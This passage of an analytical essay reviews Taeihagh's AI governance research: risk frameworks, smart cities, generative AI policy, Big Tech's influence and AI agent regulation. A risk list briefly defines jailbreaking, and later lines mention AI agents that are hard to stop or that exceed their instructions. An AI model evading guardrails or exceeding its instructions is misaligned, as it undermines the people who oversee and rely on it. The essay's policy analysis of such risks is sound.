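In another article in the issue, Dickinson and colleagues found similar tensions in Australia and New Zealand through interviews with policymakers, care providers, robot suppliers and technology experts. One dilemma was that a robot could help people live independently while keeping them under surveillance. Others concerned how robots change human contact and the relationship between caregivers and the people they care for. Taeihagh's summary of the study lists no care recipients, who have the most at stake, among the interviewees.

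### Tracing a harm back to its cause

In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) tried to link risks to the parts of a system a developer would need to fix, which a list of risks doesn't do. The lead author was Samson Tan, a computer scientist at NUS and the software company Salesforce, not Si Ying Tan of the care robot study. The three argued that draft laws and assessment tools often left "risk" undefined, which created loopholes and encouraged assessors to look only for harms that were easy to measure.

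Their framework divides risks into two levels. First-order risks are the ways a system can fail because of choices made in planning, designing and building it. Second-order risks are the harms that follow once the system is in use: injury, discrimination, security breaches, loss of privacy, environmental damage and losses to the organisation. A final category covers other ethical harms, such as manipulation.

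Application risk, one of nine first-order risks, depends on what the system is for. A slightly inaccurate essay-marking program does little harm if it comments on ungraded homework, but it could change a student's future if it marks a national exam. Tan and colleagues therefore assess a system in its setting instead of judging a whole technology.

The other eight are easiest to follow in a self-driving car. The paper has no single worked case, but many of its examples involve vehicles:

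| First-order risk | What could go wrong | What could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplication | a driver leaves the seat of a car that still needs one | sensors that slow the car to a stop |
| Algorithm | the software is poor at recognising people | choosing a model by its results on similar tasks |
| Training data | a car trained in Sweden has never met a kangaroo | data that matches the place of use |
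| Robustness | the car takes the moon for a traffic light | training on unusual or misleading inputs |
| Design | nobody specified the weather it must handle | a precise statement of operating conditions |
| Implementation | a shared software library contains a bug | code review and testing |
| Control | nobody can take over in time | fast manual overrides and trained supervisors |
| Emergent behaviour | cars coordinate at speeds that endanger other drivers | limiting how many such cars interact |

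The last remedy is an inference from the paper's point that such behaviour becomes more likely as more systems interact.

The kangaroo case shows how the levels connect. The developer trains the car on Swedish roads, then sells it in Australia. The perception software fails to identify a kangaroo, the car doesn't avoid it, and the passengers are hurt. The injury is a second-order harm, but the developer could have prevented it by testing the car on Australian data. The company may also lose money and its reputation, which is another second-order risk.

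The framework also qualifies Taeihagh's general point about opacity, since some systems are easier to understand than others. A decision tree has rules that a person can read, while a neural network is much harder to interpret. Where a mistake would be serious, a regulator could therefore demand a more readable method, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Whether humans supervise an automated system also has large effects. Tan and colleagues describe a property company whose automated system bought more than 6,000 houses after its price forecasts failed during the pandemic. The company lost over $420 million, while a competitor that used human supervision was relatively unharmed. But supervision can blur responsibility, since it may be unclear whether the person or the machine should have acted.

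Tan and colleagues claim that fixing first-order risks will "naturally mitigate" second-order ones, but one of their own examples shows that this isn't always true. If private self-driving cars work well, people may give up public transport and put more vehicles on the road. A better algorithm might then increase the environmental damage, so regulators would need a transport policy as well as a technical check.

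The paper's method is also limited to identifying risks. It defines risk as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood but leaves estimating both to other methods, so a company could complete the whole table without learning which problem to fix first.

The paper warns that a team building on another company's pretrained model has less control over the training data, and that outside researchers may be unable to examine it. This part of the framework has become more important with general-purpose AI. A hospital that buys a chatbot may therefore carry first-order risks it did not create and cannot inspect. Assigning responsibility only to the final user would not address those risks.

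### States with less capacity

All these methods require skilled officials, whom many governments lack. Tan and Taeihagh (2020), in *Smart City Governance in Developing Countries*, studied places where this shortage is common. A smart city uses digital technology, such as sensors and connected devices, to run urban services. Tan and Taeihagh searched two academic databases for studies from 2009 to 2019 and kept 56 of 3,928 results.

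They concluded that the technology could succeed only alongside social, economic, legal and regulatory reforms. Governments needed to provide basic infrastructure, raise revenue, train people, include those without digital access and write clear rules for technological risks. Governments also needed to protect the environment, encourage citizen participation and support start-ups. High maintenance costs and large informal economies made this harder. A city that bought sensors before meeting its residents' basic needs could end up with an expensive project that served few of them.

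The evidence comes mostly from case studies and a small number of surveys, so it can't show which reform matters most. It also leans towards India and China. The review lists 19 studies for India and 12 for China, but only one each for Ghana, Nepal and Egypt. The review's conclusions may therefore fit a big Indian city better than a small, poor state.

The review also lists many reforms without putting them in order. In his earlier work on policy networks, Taeihagh dealt with this problem by asking which measures depend on others. A government probably needs revenue before it can train enough specialists, and specialists before it can write and enforce good rules on technological risk. Applying the network method to one of these cities would have made the advice more useful.

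Adaptive governance is especially demanding for such states. Singapore could assess vehicles, analyse incidents and revise permissions as trials went on. A government without the staff to do this may keep temporary rules long after they are outdated, or rely on the companies to tell it what to change. It might do better to start with a few simple duties, such as compulsory insurance and accident reporting, and borrow technical standards from elsewhere. Borrowed standards would still need local checks, as the case of the Swedish car and the kangaroo shows.

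## Generative AI and the power of technology companies, 2024 to 2026

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in data. It reached millions of people after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, without a trial period or special rules. Governments that wanted to regulate it early had missed their first chance. Taeihagh's work from 2024 onwards deals with what governments can still do and the influence that the companies behind the leading models have over policy.

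### A framework for generative AI

In *Governance of Generative AI* (2025), Taeihagh introduced a second special issue of *Policy and Society*, four years after the one on AI in general. The article begins with the ways generative systems can fail. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government summarised it for public managers in ANZSOG's *A framework for governance of Generative AI* (2025). The main risks are:

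- *Hallucination*: the system invents something, such as a court case that never took place.
- *Jailbreaking*: a user manipulates the model into giving answers that its guardrails would normally block.
- *Training data*: unfiltered material from the internet brings in bias, misinformation and private details.
- *Leakage*: the model reveals sensitive information.
- *Opacity*: nobody can trace how the model reached its answer.
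- *Control*: the more autonomously a system works, the harder it may be to regain control when it malfunctions.

The article also lists design and implementation risks. Like training data and control, these were already in the 2022 framework by Tan and colleagues. Hallucination and jailbreaking are the strongest reasons for rules that change over time. A model can answer a question correctly in a test and wrongly the next day, and users keep finding new ways around guardrails, so a single inspection before release can't establish whether the model is safe.

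The article then discusses problems for society and government, including copyright, privacy, amplified bias, misinformation, fraud, lost work in the creative industries, imbalances of power, limited public engagement and the need for international cooperation. These problems need very different remedies. A court can settle a copyright dispute between a publisher and an AI company, but a criminal who clones a relative's voice to steal money won't follow a code of practice. A framework that covers both has to be quite general.

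Under Taeihagh's framework, governance should be adaptive, participatory and proactive. Adaptive governance means making rules step by step, with sandboxes and pilot programmes, as Taeihagh had already recommended for AI. Participatory governance gives the public and other affected groups a larger role. Proactive governance means acting on expected harms before they spread. To govern this way, governments need to train their staff, try new regulatory methods and protect citizens and democratic values.

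Sandboxes and pilots are the only recommendations in ANZSOG's summary specific enough to carry out as written. A health ministry could let two hospitals draft discharge letters with a chatbot for six months, count the errors and then decide whether to extend the scheme. It would still have to choose in advance what error rate would end the trial. It would also learn little from the pilot about how patients use the same chatbot at home. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, found that sandboxes benefit the participating firms but that there is little evidence on whether they are good policy.

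The other recommendations need more detail before an official could act on them. Training staff is useful, but a ministry has to know which skills it lacks and what it can pay. Participation is even vaguer, since it could mean anything from an online survey to a citizens' panel whose advice the government must respond to.

*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) had already made a similar proposal, with roles and activities for each actor. It also acknowledged that adaptive governance could bring too little oversight, too little depth, uncertainty about the rules and regulatory capture. Capture is the most awkward of these risks for Taeihagh, because his research with two co-authors suggests that the largest companies are already involved in almost every part of policymaking.

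### Technology companies and the policy process

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the multiple streams framework to explain policy change. In the problem stream, researchers, journalists and others draw attention to an issue. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often before anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Change becomes likely when the three streams come together in a "policy window", which a dramatic focusing event can help open.

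Kingdon treated the streams as largely independent. Suppose deepfake scams empty thousands of savings accounts. Academics measure the losses, a software firm offers a detection tool, and ministers facing an election want to act. The streams are no longer independent if one company funds the academics, carries the news about the scams, sells the tool and lobbies the ministers.

This is the worry behind *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024), by Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Taeihagh, which also appeared in the 2025 special issue. They treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. A poster of the study by Khanal and colleagues sets out how the companies enter each stream:

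| Stream | What is at stake | How large technology companies take part |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | which issues matter and how people understand them | hiring leading researchers, funding academic work, buying advertising, sponsoring journalism |
| Policy | which solutions are workable and acceptable | owning digital infrastructure, which makes technical solutions cheaper for governments to adopt |
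| Politics | which interests and moods prevail | lobbying, financing political actors, exchanging staff with government, shaping debate on their platforms |

Khanal and colleagues argue that the companies' work in the problem stream encourages "technological solutionism", the belief that social problems need technical answers. Governments then buy more technology, which increases the companies' influence. Generative AI adds to that influence because a company that once ranked other people's articles can now supply the answer itself. The company may also spot an emerging issue in its data and be the first to frame it.

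DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, a summary of the article, gives two examples. The first is Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had publicly raised concerns about the risks of new kinds of AI. Her firing shows a conflict of interest in company research, but one case can't show how common the problem is. The second, Amazon's ownership of the *Washington Post*, is mistaken. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, bought the newspaper himself in 2013, so the example better illustrates a rich owner's influence than a company's.

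Most of the evidence shows that companies are present in policymaking and spend money on it. Much less of it shows what they get in return. On research funding, for instance, the poster reports that experts are concerned about "academic capture", but it does not show that funded researchers reach conclusions more favorable to the companies.

The article's main theoretical contribution is a technology stream centred on large companies. Scholars had already proposed a technology stream built around innovation, but Khanal and colleagues argue that large companies use their influence mainly to serve themselves and only secondarily to promote innovation. The change of emphasis is reasonable, but it is less clear that the framework needs a fourth stream. The poster sorts its evidence into Kingdon's original three streams, and a reader could accept all of that evidence while treating technology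 as a source of power within each.

### "Super policy entrepreneurs"

Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs are people who invest time, money or reputation in promoting a solution and wait for a window to open. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh argue that large technology companies have outgrown this role in three ways:

- *Streams*: they are prominent in all of them, while an ordinary entrepreneur mostly tries to join streams that other people control.
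- *Stages*: they have influence from agenda-setting through to evaluation. A company might lobby for a digital health scheme, run its servers and then supply the data that officials use to judge it.
- *Subsystems*: they work across many policy fields and across borders. An article that NUS published about the study in August 2026 contrasts them with oil and drug companies, which concentrate on matters close to their own industries.

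According to Khanal and colleagues, these features together give the companies "unprecedented" influence and let them both affect how policy windows open and exploit them.

The super policy entrepreneur is an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that researchers compare with real cases. Khanal and colleagues say only that large technology companies approximate it, and they accept that the effects depend on institutions and politics. The NUS article adds that the companies are not all alike, that states are far from passive and that a public backlash can still stop a company from getting what it wants.

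These limits make the claim more believable but harder to test. No real company has to fit an ideal type exactly, so finding one that doesn't fit can't refute it. The companies NUS names as examples, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Alibaba, vary a lot. Nvidia mainly sells chips and has no search engine or social network to shape public debate with. Alibaba answers to a government that halted the share sale of its affiliate Ant in 2020. Scoring each company separately on streams, stages and subsystems would show whether "Big Tech" is one kind of actor.

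Khanal and colleagues had also expected more clashes between companies and governments. Instead, as governments took up generative AI for everyday work, they saw a move towards what Taeihagh called "symbiosis". They deserve credit for reporting the surprise. But the theory is compatible with both outcomes if clashes would have shown companies challenging the state and cooperation shows the state depending on companies.

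The claim would be weaker if banks, consultancies or oil companies worked across just as many streams, stages and policy fields, because technology companies would then not be distinctive. It would also be weaker if technology companies often failed to get the laws they wanted. To test this, researchers could choose a set of bills before the outcomes are known, record what the companies want and compare it with the final laws. "Unprecedented" would be the wrong word for their influence if they did no better than trade unions or small firms, or if several countries passed strict laws despite the technology companies' united opposition.

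A few other studies come closer to such a test. *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* traces what Google and Meta did about the EU's Digital Services Act, from its announcement in 2020 to its adoption. It concludes that a law meant to constrain large platforms confirmed them as gatekeepers, because the companies had quietly shaped the available options. Tracing one decision step by step gives better evidence of influence than a lobbying total, but this study covers only one law and two companies.

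AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is broader but shallower. It found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The articles came from a few periods of intense lobbying, so the count doesn't measure how often companies succeed in general. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that AI came to dominate technology lobbying in Washington in 2025, displacing older disputes over privacy and social media. This is also evidence of lobbying effort, and the results have yet to be measured.

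Governments may also have their own reasons for regulating these companies lightly. *Public-Private Powerplays in Generative AI Era* (2024) describes the American government as worried about its technology companies but working closely with them to stay ahead of China. A weak law could therefore reflect national strategy more than lobbying. In the NUS article, Taeihagh similarly says that the race between the two countries makes each less willing to regulate its own firms.

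Economic growth is another possible reason. Taeihagh noted that AI-related capital spending drove roughly half of America's real growth in the first half of 2025. Data & Society (2026) attributed almost all of the growth to investment in data centres and information processing technology. That category is wider than AI, which may explain part of the gap. On either figure, a government has a motive to protect the industry even without lobbying.

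### Ulnicane's "governance fix"

Another article in the 2025 issue, Ulnicane's *Governance fix* (2024), criticises how governments have responded to generative AI so far. It examines three early international efforts: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the UK's AI Safety Summit. These efforts had several overlapping centres of decision-making that worked together, but a few rich countries dominated them.

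Ulnicane's main complaint is that they treated generative AI as a set of risks to manage. They said little about what the technology should be for or which direction innovation should take, and they gave the public a small role even though it was using the technology widely. Ulnicane calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix". The alternative is for citizens to help shape the technology towards social benefit, and for governments to use broad participation to correct the imbalance of power.

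For example, a risk manager at a school would ask whether an AI tutor gives wrong answers or leaks pupils' data. Under Ulnicane's approach, parents, teachers and pupils would also say whether they want an AI tutor and what they would rather spend the money on, since a tutor could pass every safety test and still be a poor choice.

Taeihagh agrees with much of this. *Governance of Generative AI* lists limited public engagement and imbalances of power among the problems, and endorses broader participation in its account of the special issue. In August 2026 Taeihagh called discussion of technology "technocratic" and said that leaving decisions to a few experts could make societies less prepared for scams, deepfakes and the erosion of local culture.

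Taeihagh and Ulnicane differ more on where to start. Taeihagh's article starts with system failures and then discusses how to govern them, which is close to the framing that Ulnicane criticises. Under that framing, the public may end up only advising on how to introduce a technology that officials have already decided to use.

Ulnicane's remedy relies on governments to rebalance power, but the work by Khanal and colleagues suggests that a government that runs its services on a company's models may not want to. Public participation could still help if it came before the purchase, when officials can more easily decline.

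### From vehicles to AI agents

In November 2025, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy extended Taeihagh's adaptive governance from vehicles to AI. It described a Singapore "playbook" of starting with small trials, turning the lessons into standards, involving industry and researchers, building public trust and continuing to revise. It cited AI measures from July 2025 as examples, including a Global AI Assurance Sandbox where firms test their systems against governance standards, a guide to technologies that protect privacy, and a national standard for data protection.

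These measures resemble the vehicle programme in form but give the state less control. Driverless cars could not use public roads without meeting Singapore's safety and insurance rules, but an AI company can release its product without joining the assurance sandbox. Regulators may learn a lot about the firms that volunteer for the sandbox, but those are probably not the firms they most need to watch.

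The school also cited two studies by Taeihagh and colleagues. The first, from 2023, found technical, motivational, economic, political, legal and ethical barriers to sharing the data that autonomous systems need, and recommended sharing it within sandboxes. The second, from 2024, found that Singaporeans were less willing to use autonomous systems if they saw them as risky, and more willing if they expected them to work well and be easy to use, if people around them approved, and if they trusted the government to govern the systems.

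The second study gives officials a reason to earn public trust, but it measures people's willingness to use a technology that somebody else has chosen, not whether they have a say in the rules. A government could raise adoption through a good publicity campaign without addressing Ulnicane's objection.

AI agents are a harder test of the move from vehicles to software. An agent plans and carries out a task over several steps. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, give the example of a holiday. A generative system writes an itinerary, while an agent also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other plans. The traveller can notice and ignore a flight that the generative system invents, but an agent that acts on a mistake may have spent the money before the traveller notices.

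The abstract of *Governance of Generative AI* does not mention agents. The closest topic is its control risk, which concerns systems with different degrees of autonomy. That covers the difficulty of stopping an agent, but a regulator would also need rules on what an agent may buy, sign or delete, and on who is liable when it exceeds its instructions.

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. According to Raji and Bashir, it appeared to be the only formal framework devoted to such systems, with no equivalent in the EU or the United States. The framework describes agents by common features, such as being able to plan and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal, and notes that there is no agreed exact definition. A loose description is easy to update, which suits adaptive governance, but it would be a weak basis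 for fines or licences.

As with driverless cars, Singapore wrote its framework before most other countries had rules, but after the technology was in use outside the laboratory. Raji and Bashir cite a KPMG survey in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third.

Raji and Bashir also give a reason to doubt how far lessons from vehicles apply to agents. They excluded 552 papers on physical autonomous devices from their review because governing those devices differs from governing software. An agent may run as thousands of copies on servers in another country, so a regulator would have to limit its access to accounts, payments and tools rather than confine it to a test route.

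No document shows that Taeihagh's research shaped the agent framework. The documented ties are that Taeihagh once sat on AI Singapore's scientific committee and that the programme helped to fund Taeihagh's first study of technology companies with Khanal and Zhang. These ties show that the state supported the research and sought Taeihagh's expertise, but not that officials used the findings.

### Agreements between states

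In the August 2026 NUS article, Taeihagh turned to problems that one country's rules can't solve. Taeihagh proposed a "minimum viable agreement" between major powers on the most dangerous uses of AI, to stop the United States and China from racing to weaken their own regulation. Taeihagh also recommended that other countries cooperate regionally and negotiate with technology companies as blocs.

A narrow agreement has an advantage, because rivals who disagree about privacy or copyright may still fear the same catastrophe. The article doesn't specify which uses the agreement would cover or how each side would check the other, and those would probably be the hardest parts to negotiate. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Taeihagh's call for wider participation, because a deal between a few powerful governments about extreme risks would look a lot like the "governance fix".

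Singapore proposed a broader plan at the United Nations the following month. Foreign Affairs Minister Vivian Balakrishnan said that countries needed common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Shared tests could help with verification, which a minimal agreement leaves unresolved. The UN also gives small states a formal voice that they would lack in a deal between Washington and Beijing, though talks among nearly 200 countries are likely to be slower. Both the plan and Taeihagh's work support international cooperation, but the timing alone is not evidence that one led to the other.

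Regional blocs address a different problem, the weak bargaining position of countries that depend on foreign technology. Macquarie University's *Southeast Asia's costly AI bargain with US tech giants* describes how American companies reach customers in the region through partnerships with local telecommunications firms. These partnerships place the companies' models inside existing data flows and influence governance frameworks. About 83% of firms in the region are still at an early stage of adopting AI, so governments have some time to agree on common terms for data access, safety testing and switching suppliers. But each government may be tempted to accept a data centre or a cheap deal on its own, and a bloc would have less bargaining power once several members had done so.
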